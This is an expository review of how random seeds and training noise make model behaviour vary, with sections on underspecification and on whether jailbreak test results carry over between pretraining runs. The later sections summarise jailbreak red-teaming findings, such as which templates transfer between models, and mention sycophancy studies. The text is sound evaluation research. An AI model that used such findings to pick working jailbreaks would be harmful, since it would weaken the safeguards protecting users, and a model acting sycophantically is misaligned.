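| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly varied, but ambiguity reached about 50 per cent, compared with mostly below 20 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so the high figure for CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on including poor models. On several datasets, a minority of cases accounted for the conflicts, while on the two image datasets the conflicts were spread more widely.

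On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the smallest Rashomon sets but the highest ambiguity. The sets were small because accuracy varied more, which left fewer models close to the best one. A smaller set should be less likely to include a model that disagrees, so the high ambiguity is strong evidence that different starting weights lead to different answers. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

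These results only partly match those of Summers and Dinneen, who found that every source of randomness had about the same effect. The image networks fit that pattern fairly well, but the small tabular networks do not. Apicella and colleagues changed the data and the architecture together, so they cannot tell which is responsible. The amount of training may also matter. When Jordan (2023) trained image networks for only four epochs in *Calibrated Chaos*, varying the starting weights alone gave 26 per cent less variance in accuracy than varying everything. In runs of 32 epochs or more, one source alone produced almost all of the variance.

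Two models can also reach the same answer in different ways. Apicella and colleagues used several methods to estimate which input features contributed most to a prediction, then compared the top features of models that agreed. The overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, though the difference was small for images. These estimates are a reason not to treat agreement on a test set as proof that two models are interchangeable, although they do not establish how a network computes its answer.

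### Language models from different seeds

A language model gives probabilities for tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so counting changed decisions would miss most of the variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the expected KL divergence per token instead:

D = E_{context} E_{θ,θ′} KL( p_θ(· | context) ‖ p_θ′(· | context) )

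For each context, they compared the next-token probabilities of two models, θ and θ′, that differed only in their seeds, and averaged the results over pairs of models and over contexts. They used models from the open Pythia family in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds per size. The contexts came from a 4,662-token sample of text that the models had not trained on.

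The models did not simply grow more alike as they improved. Fehlauer and colleagues distinguish four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Almost constant | All tokens still have nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is, mostly regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the context, which each model does differently |
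| From 2,000 | Falls slowly, if at all | Predictions stabilise, especially in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, including in the third phase, when all the models moved closer to the true distribution of text but further from one another. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs are converging on the same model.

In the last phase, the larger models became more alike again, and the larger the model, the faster this happened. The smallest models hardly converged and finished training about as far apart as they had started. This agrees with the weaker sensitivity that Liu and colleagues saw in the larger of their two language models. But the largest Pythia models in this comparison are tiny by current standards, and an auditor cannot tell from this trend alone how far two runs of a frontier model would differ.

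The average also hides large differences between tokens. Predictions of frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the" became stable across seeds, while predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more. For rare tokens, predictions from models with different seeds differed more after training than before. This matters for audits of deleted personal data, which may depend on an unusual name or a detail that occurs in only one document. Even if a reference model is reliable on ordinary prose, another seed may not reproduce its loss on that name or detail.

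### Is variation between runs harmless?

Jordan argues that most of the variation between training runs is harmless. He trained about 350,000 image networks to find out whether runs with higher test scores are better in general or only happen to do well on the pictures in that test.

In one experiment, a network was trained 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the 10,000 test pictures were split into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. After full training, the best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second, and the best single network was no better than average. If a developer trains many times and reports the highest score, that score is therefore mostly due to luck, and the model will probably do no better than the others on new pictures.

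Jordan explains this by showing that the networks' mistakes are nearly independent. One test picture was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If success on one had no bearing on the other, both would be right in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.84. The test score then behaves like the average of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own odds, and only variation beyond that reveals a real difference in quality. If eᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong, the estimate is

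real variance = n/(n − 1) · [ variance of test error − (1/n²) · Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) ]

In a later version of the work, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), accuracy on the test pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar pictures was only 0.033 points.

He also argues that some variation is unavoidable in a well-calibrated recipe. In such a recipe, if 30 to 40 per cent of runs label certain pictures as cats, about 30 to 40 per cent of those pictures are cats. A recipe that gave the same answers every time could have this property only if it made no mistakes. For a calibrated recipe with two possible answers and little real variation in quality between runs, the variance of the test error is approximately the average error divided by 2n, where n is the number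 of test cases. With an error of 10 per cent and 10,000 cases, that gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points.

The argument is convincing for an audit that measures only average accuracy on data like the training data, and one well-trained model may be enough for that. But the argument does not hold for every training recipe. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated real standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

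Jordan's results support the opposite conclusion for audits of single cases. The average is stable because the variations in thousands of answers cancel out, but an audit of one person's record or one dangerous request depends on a single answer. Two of his fully trained networks still disagreed on about 5 per cent of the test pictures. A single retraining would not show an auditor that networks trained with the same recipe give different answers for the first picture above.

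A stable average error rate also does not protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs. If two versions of a filter each let through 1 per cent of harmful messages, but different ones, they are equally safe against a random harmful message. An attacker who can try many messages, however, will look for those that the deployed version lets through, and a list of the other version's failures may do little to help block them.

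Agreement between runs does not prove safety either. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that biased data can lead every model in a Rashomon set to rate the same qualified people as risky. More models trained on that data would then show low ambiguity and all make the same mistake.

Jordan himself qualifies the claim for test data that differ from the training data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated the real standard deviation of their accuracy on several kinds of pictures. It was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.179 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a percentage point on average. Networks that did well on sketches were no more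 likely than others to do well on ObjectNet, so an auditor could not have identified a generally more robust run by testing on only one of these two datasets.

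## Which behaviours does a good test score leave undetermined?

A good test score mostly settles how often a model is right on inputs like those in the test. It can leave open how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, which of several clues it relies on and how well it works for a particular group of people. This is called underspecification, which means that the training recipe and its test score together do not determine some behaviour that matters in use. Two reference models with the same score may therefore differ in the property an auditor wants to compare.

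### A model with two identical clues

Suppose a developer trains a simple model to predict a number y from two features, x₁ and x₂:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In every training example, both features equal y. For an input (a, a), the model predicts (w₁ + w₂)a, so it is right whenever the two weights add up to 1. For the new input (1, −1), it predicts w₁ − w₂, which the training data do not constrain.

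| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (3, 3) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 5 |

A million more examples of the same kind would not help. An ordinary test set would not help either, because the features are equal there too and all four models get a perfect score.

In this model, the random starting weights determine the answer. If the loss is the squared error, its slope is 2(prediction − y)x₁ with respect to the first weight and 2(prediction − y)x₂ with respect to the second. Since x₁ = x₂, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) adds 0.4 to each weight, ends at (0.7, 0.3) and predicts 0.4 for the new input. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8) and predicts −0.6.

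Real features are rarely identical, but they often occur together. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad give the example of bird photographs in which the bird's shape and the background predict the label equally well. A model that has to recognise birds in street scenes must rely on shape, but nothing in the photographs indicates this. The developer has to supply that knowledge, which depends on the task. For traffic signs, it could make sense to prioritise colour over shape.

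### How stress tests reveal the problem

The central study is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, who published a revised journal version in 2022. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified if it can return "many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". This concept is close to multiplicity, but it focuses on what happens when people use the models.

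The researchers train several models with one recipe, changing only the random seed, and confirm that all do about equally well on the ordinary test. They then apply stress tests, which check requirements that the ordinary test doesn't cover. If the results of a stress test vary a lot with the seed, the recipe doesn't determine the behaviour being tested.

Some stress tests break down the results by group, such as patients with different skin types. Others use a different kind of input, such as blurred photographs or images from an unfamiliar camera. Testers can also change one detail of an input, such as a pronoun, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

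Repeating the training also helps to find the cause of a failure. If backgrounds predict the labels in the training photographs better than shapes do, most well-trained models will rely on backgrounds and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a mismatch between training and use as a separate problem from underspecification, where only some runs fail. An auditor who sees only one model fail cannot tell which problem it has.

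### Photographs and medical images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks on ImageNet photographs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks will typically differ by about half a point on the ordinary pictures and 11 points on the pixelated ones.

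More pretraining did not remove the problem. The researchers also took a larger network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it with 30 different seeds. Accuracy again varied much more on some stress tests than on the ordinary test.

A network's result on one stress test also poorly predicted its result on another. A network that does well on pixelated images may do badly when the contrast changes. Similarly, Jordan found that networks that did well on sketches had no advantage on objects in unusual positions.

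The medical experiments used ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and ten that recognise skin conditions. The eye models' performance varied more between seeds on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than it did on the ordinary test. The skin models' overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy for some skin types was not. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists in medical imaging than of how large it is.

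D'Amour and colleagues also examined 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from health records. The models differed in how much they relied on patients' physiology and how much on signs of how the hospital operates. A model that relies on hospital routines could go wrong when the routines change, even if the patients stay the same. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, point out that medical reporting guidelines have long included "external validation", which means testing a model beyond the setting it was developed in.

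In their language experiments, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. Some of the fine-tuned models relied more than others on correlations between gender and occupation. Two other groups have studied repeated runs of BERT in more detail.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 ordinary test examples. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of the examples, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of them.

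The models differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

In the simplest case, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. If the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 per cent, for a model that wrongly judged every time that the second sentence followed from the first, to 66.2 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

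HANS has six main categories of examples. The models were reasonably consistent on five, but on the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. An auditor who left out that category would have found little reason to train more than one model.

Some evidence suggests that the models had settled on different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the loss between pairs of these models. Those that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples lay in one low-loss region and those that failed badly lay in another, even though all had started from the same pretrained weights.

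### Repeating the pretraining

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. They then tested the models for gender bias using Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly each model linked each occupation with one gender, and how closely this correlated with the actual share of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A correlation of zero means the model's errors do not follow occupational stereotypes.

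Accuracy was similar for all seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 per cent, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from training the small classifier that resolves the pronouns, which the researchers did five times per model, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot.

Variation between training runs can easily mislead someone who trains one model of each kind. Sellam and colleagues imagine a developer who measures a bias of 0.35 in a model and 0.25 after correcting it. The developer then trains a new model with the correction in place from the beginning and measures 0.30. This third figure comes from a different run, so it could be higher than 0.25 by chance rather than because correcting a model late works better than correcting it early. Data attribution based on a single retraining carries the same risk.

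### Language models that generate text

Chatbots, unlike BERT, are based on models that generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result for these models. The study added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family, giving ten seeds for each of the five sizes discussed above (up to 410 million weights). Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds, as was the order in which the models acquired various linguistic abilities.

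Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that coincide by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two science tests. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two models would agree 25 per cent of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time.

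In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss jumped during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably. A developer would probably notice such a run and restart it, but an auditor who trains a single reference model and has no others to compare it with might miss the problem.

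Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found larger swings in models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. This is a common scale for academic comparisons of model designs. Across eight seeds of one design, scores varied by up to:

| Test | Variation between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3 |
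| FDA (finding facts in documents) | 9 |
| SWDE (finding facts in web pages) | 8 |

Scores still varied considerably when Allen-Zhu kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights. Loss on ordinary text and one other common-sense test were relatively stable, so a researcher who checked only those two would have missed the variation in the other scores. A new design that beats an old one by 2 points in a single run at this scale may simply have had a better seed.

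Allen-Zhu's explanation is that models of this size are only beginning to acquire some skills, and chance affects which ones they acquire. In preliminary results from models with up to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion training tokens, some differences between designs that noise had previously hidden became clear. Larger models may therefore vary less on these tests, but that would not show how much they vary on skills just emerging at their own scale.

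*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026) examined whether pretraining loss can identify the better runs. The researchers pretrained 278 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each on the same task. Among models whose pretraining loss was within 5 per cent, performance on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data varied 7.2-fold. Only 15 of the 278 generalised well, and 2 of these were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about what random choice would give. Accuracy on inputs like the fine-tuning data was no better a guide, because models that never generalised fitted those inputs as well as models that did. The study covered only one task, but on that task a developer choosing by either score would have had little chance of picking a good run.

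### How much of the spread is measurement noise?

Models can score differently on a test without differing in the quality it is meant to measure. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect these mostly reflect unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written questions. The same doubt applies to Winogender. The 25 BERT models behaved differently on its 60 occupations, but their ranking might change with 60 others.

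In Jordan's BERT experiments, mentioned above, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation across runs of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Real differences between runs made up an estimated 7 per cent or so of that variance for the smaller model and 86 per cent for the larger one.

Sellam and colleagues therefore developed the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for both sources of chance. It recalculates the result on a random sample of the models and a random sample of the test questions, with repeats allowed in both. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the conclusion depends on the particular seeds and questions used.

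They applied it to two ways of reducing gender bias, both of which use training text with randomly swapped pronouns. The 25 new models pretrained on such text from the start had an average bias of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for models that received it only in an extra final stage. Treating only the seeds as random gave a p-value of 0.005, which would normally count as strong evidence of a difference. Treating only the questions as random gave 0.053, and treating both as random gave 0.132, so the apparent advantage could well be due to chance.

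Noise from the choice of test examples cannot explain all the results above. McCoy and colleagues' models ranged from always wrong to right two-thirds of the time on a simple type of sentence, and that gap is far too wide to be noise. An auditor should be more cautious about ruling out noise when a bias test has a few dozen items.

### Can better tests and constraints solve this?

If the ordinary test leaves an important behaviour undetermined, a developer can test for that behaviour or train for it. This often works, and underspecification makes it easier because, when many models are equally accurate, adding a requirement doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

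Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 original models for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), while accuracy went from 62.6 to 62.3 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. But the models' correlations still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, so the extra training reduced bias on average without making it the same in every run.

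A developer can also train several models and keep one that passes the stress tests, but this takes many training runs when the tests are largely unrelated. If a fifth of runs pass each of three unrelated tests, only about one run in 125 will pass all three.

In the model with two identical clues, one extra requirement is enough to make every run give the same answer. If the developer requires the prediction for (1, −1) to be 0, both weights have to be 0.5. A general preference for small weights, which many recipes include, has the same effect because w₁² + w₂² is smallest there. But that shared answer may be wrong. If the first feature actually determines y and the second merely accompanied it in training, the correct prediction for (1, −1) is 1. A constraint that makes models agree can therefore still leave them wrong, unless it reflects real knowledge about the task.

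With three or more identical features, one extra requirement is not enough to determine the weights. Suppose that three features are always equal in training, so their weights must add up to 1. If the developer also requires the first two weights to be equal, the weights are (a, a, 1 − 2a) for any number a. The prediction for (1, 1, −1) is 4a − 1, which can take any value. In general, n identical features leave n − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the predictions on the training examples, and each further equation removes at most one of them.

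Developers could never write a requirement for each of a neural network's millions or billions of weights, but they need fewer than that, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output and one well-chosen requirement can settle several related behaviours. Still, a stress test covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to include, and only for the kinds of input it contains. D'Amour and Heller accept that stress testing will usually need several rounds, because the requirements and the world in which people use the models keep changing.

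An auditor can check a stated requirement on the released model without a reference. The lack of a single reference matters when the auditor wants to know whether a model behaves as it would have without certain data, because that comparison includes behaviours for which nobody has written a requirement. Jailbreak tests by Chang and colleagues show that even training aimed directly at a safety requirement can leave some behaviours undetermined.

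## Do safety test results carry over from one training run to another?

Only some safety test results carry over to a new training run. If a developer pretrains a model again on the same data and repeats the safety training, jailbreaks will probably succeed on the new model about as often as on the old one, within several percentage points, but the most effective jailbreaks will often be different. The main evidence is the October 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, which separates the effects of the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the post-training seed.

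### How the study compared 150 models

The 150 models come from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each dataset and two post-training runs on each pretrained model. The researchers took the pretrained models from DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. Each has about a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The three runs on a dataset differ only in their seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

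Chang and colleagues gave all 75 pretrained models the same post-training, including the same examples of how to refuse harmful requests, and changed only the order of the examples between the two post-training runs. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then labelled each model's 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts as refusals or non-refusals. Each model's profile is its list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt.

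To compare two profiles, the researchers calculated their correlation, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not reach 1. The researchers therefore checked how well each model's odd-numbered answers agreed with its even-numbered ones, and worked out from this how reliable the full profile was. If r is the measured correlation and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles, then

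corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

On one dataset, for example, the measured correlation between two post-trained copies of the same pretraining run averaged 0.930. The reliabilities were about 0.945, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.930/0.945, or about 0.984.

The correction seems to work well. The researchers post-trained 12 of the models again with the same seed, changing only how they divided the calculations among the GPUs. The corrected correlation between the original and repeated models was 0.9999. This also shows that hardware noise made practically no difference to the profile in post-training, unlike in pretraining.

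### The prompts that work depend on the pretraining run

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Pretraining dataset (the pretraining seed differs) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Based on the squared correlations, one model's profile accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation in its copy's profile, but only 66 per cent of the variation in the profile of a model from another run on the same data.

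Even 0.811 overstates how much two separate runs have in common, because any two models will tend to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. On 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 jailbreak templates with 300 requests, the researchers could estimate each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. When they subtracted both, the gap between copies and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Copies of one run therefore also share many weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request.

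For someone who tests a single model and hopes to apply the results to another, the differences look like this:

| Finding on the first model | Copy of the same pretraining run | New run on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt works at least nine times in ten: it does so on the second model too | 75.0% | 60.9% |
| A template is the most successful of the 91: it is also the best on the second model | 67% | 27% |
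| One template leads another by 10 to 20 percentage points: the order is reversed on the second model | 2.2% | 25.3% |

A collection of strong jailbreaks found on one model is still a reasonable test of a retrained model. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, those prompts were on average only about 7 per cent less successful on a new run from the same dataset. The ranking of the jailbreaks does not carry over well, nor does any conclusion about which one is most urgent to fix. An old collection will also omit prompts that failed on the first model but work on the second.

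The profiles are distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. For each model with one post-training seed, the researchers looked for the most similar profile among 75 models with the other seed, one from each run. They found the right run every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough in 98 per cent of attempts. They identified the dataset of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. An auditor might use such a test to check which pretrained model a chatbot was built on, but the study tried it only on models with the same post-training recipe.

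### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The starting weights were bit-for-bit identical and the data order was the same, but the hardware and some of the software differed. The average correlation among the original and the two reruns was 0.844. On the same dataset, the correlation was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

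The two reruns used the same hardware and software as each other, yet their correlation was only 0.851. This is expected from the experiments on rounding errors. In short test runs with the same seed, the weights already differed after the first step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94 per cent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

The small benefit of reusing the seed may not hold generally. On harmless prompts, included to test whether models refuse too much, runs with the same seed were slightly less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). These results come from one original run and two repeats, which are too few to tell whether a shared seed helps a little or not at all. They do show that sharing a seed cannot replace sharing a pretraining run.

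### How often a model breaks is a different question

The correlations don't show how often a model breaks. An invented example with four prompts illustrates this:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **40%** | **50%** |

Models A and B have a correlation of 1, although B is safer on every prompt. Models A and C have the same average, but their correlation is 0.8, and the prompts that work best on A are different from those that work best on C.

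In the real models, the dataset had little influence on which jailbreak prompts worked but a large influence on how often they worked on average, accounting for 49 per cent of the variance. A plausible explanation is that the data affect how readily a model refuses in general, while chance in pretraining affects which prompts get past its refusals. The study did not test this explanation.

A mix-up during the study shows that an auditor who compares only refusal rates can miss a difference between models. To check their post-training, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce the released chat version of OLMo 2 1B from the published pretrained model. Their version's refusal rates were within 3 percentage points of the official one's on all seven sources of prompts. But the two profiles had an uncorrected correlation of only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of the researchers' own post-training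 seeds. They then compared the weights and found that the institute had built its chat model on a different pretrained version. Starting from that version raised the correlation to 0.949.

The averages are also less dependable than they may seem, because the dataset accounts for only half of the variance. Suppose a developer tests whether filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data makes models safer by training one model with the filter and one without. Chang and colleagues simulated such comparisons for every pair of datasets, taking one model from each. In 23.4 per cent of cases, the two models ranked in the opposite order to the averages over all six models per dataset. The true error rate may be higher, since each average included the model under test.

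One model's average non-refusal rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its dataset, and the datasets differed from each other by about as much (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Averaging over three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, reduces the error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. Post-training a single pretraining run three times would help much less. The study's variance figures imply an error of about 3.0 points, because all three models share whatever is unusual about that run.

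### Do errors by the judge explain the pattern?

WildGuard often mislabels refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 383 answers by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. After weighting the sample to represent all the answers, they counted 30 per cent as compliance, while WildGuard counted 55 per cent. Correcting for this lowers the models' average non-refusal rate from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent. The study's absolute rates, and differences of a few points between them, should therefore be read with caution.

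Correlations are less sensitive to this problem, and would not change if the judge exaggerated all of a model's rates by the same factor. The greater danger is that two copies of one pretraining run may write almost the same answers. The judge would then make the same mistakes on both, and they would appear more alike than they are.

To test this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Using their labels, the correlation between copies was 0.156 higher than the correlation between separate runs. Using the judge's labels for the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The gap is therefore not an artefact of the judge's labels, although they may exaggerate it. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the human labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The two researchers often disagreed about what counts as a refusal, but each one's labels showed a gap when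 used alone.

### Would larger models behave in the same way?

All 150 models come from one family and went through one post-training procedure. Chang and colleagues varied the safety data for one pretraining dataset, and the gap between copies and separate runs hardly changed (from 0.175 to 0.178). When they repeated the comparison with smaller models, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights and 0.211 at 300 million, compared with 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes on one dataset are too few to tell whether the drop at the largest size is the start of a trend.

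Leading chatbots are far larger than the models in the study and go through much more post-training. The study left out the reinforcement learning stages that even OLMo 2 1B received. Longer safety training might make separate pretraining runs more alike by leaving fewer gaps, or it might only make the gaps rarer but no more predictable. The results from models with a billion weights don't show which is more likely.

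For larger models, most of the available evidence concerns fine-tuning seeds, which take much less compute to vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on each of two instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share that a model fulfilled.

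In the most extreme case, the same model fine-tuned on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of this gap comes from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. But with 440 requests, that randomness should produce a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points, so five tests of one model would typically span less than 5 points. The seed probably accounts for much of the 9-point difference, even though this difference is the largest of many the researchers could have reported.

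The main finding of Fraser and colleagues, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. Choosing tokens more randomly had a smaller effect. It made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

A study of much larger models shows how one seed can suggest a false trend. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much training it takes to correct unwanted behaviours in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. One was sycophancy, meaning the tendency to choose whichever answer matches an opinion the user has just stated. Canale counted the correction as successful once a model matched the user's view in at most 55 per cent of cases, with 50 per cent as the neutral level.

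Each smaller model had three fine-tuning seeds, but the 72-billion-parameter model at first had only one. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples to reach the target, far more than the next two sizes down, so sycophancy seemed much harder to correct in the largest model. Canale then added two seeds, and both runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. The first run had needed at least eight times as many.

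This changed the estimated trend. If the computing power needed for the correction grows in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of weights, then an α above 1 means that it grows faster than the model. For models with at least 7 billion weights, the estimate of α fell from 1.22 to 0.93 when the two seeds were included. Both estimates are very uncertain, but someone who saw only the first might have concluded that larger models are becoming disproportionately hard to correct.

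The size of the difference is partly due to how Canale measured it. The first run hovered around the 55 per cent target, so small fluctuations could delay success by thousands of examples. Many safety evaluations also use a pass mark and can magnify small differences between runs in the same way. All three runs started from the same released model, so they show that fine-tuning seeds can matter at 72 billion weights, but not how much a second pretraining run would differ.

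### Does pretraining always matter more than fine-tuning?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases. They tested language models for 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

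The researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the instruction dataset its own developers had used and on the other model's, with three seeds per combination. The resulting bias scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instructions. On a measure of how well separated the groups are, which has a maximum of 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. Even the better grouping was loose, and individual biases sometimes changed considerably with the seed. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

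Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, and they suggest looking for causes such as the composition of the training text. But OLMo and T5 differ in data, design, size and the chance events of training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The jailbreak results suggest that chance could matter, because behaviour there also depended on the pretrained model, and most of that effect remained when the data and design were the same. Testing whether this also holds for cognitive biases would require several pretraining runs of one recipe.

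By contrast, older studies of repeated BERT training found that changing the fine-tuning seed affected answers on ordinary tasks more than changing the pretraining seed did, as Chang and colleagues note. There are at least three possible reasons.

The seed controls different things in different studies. In the 100 fine-tuned BERT models discussed earlier, for example, it also set the starting weights of a small classifier. In the jailbreak study, the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, and no part of the network started from scratch. The post-training also used more than 860,000 worked examples, which may have made results vary less between seeds than a small task dataset would.

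The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task teaches a model to answer questions much like those in the test, so different pretrained models may end up giving similar answers. Chang and colleagues, however, removed prompts that overlapped heavily with their post-training data, and jailbreaks are designed to get around what a model has learned about refusing. In such cases the model's answers may depend more on what it learned in pretraining. Two observations fit this explanation. Measures of bias in BERT, which task fine-tuning doesn't directly address, changed with the pretraining seed. And for harmful requests without a jailbreak, which are closer to the safety training, separate pretraining runs had a correlation of 0.890 instead of 0.814.

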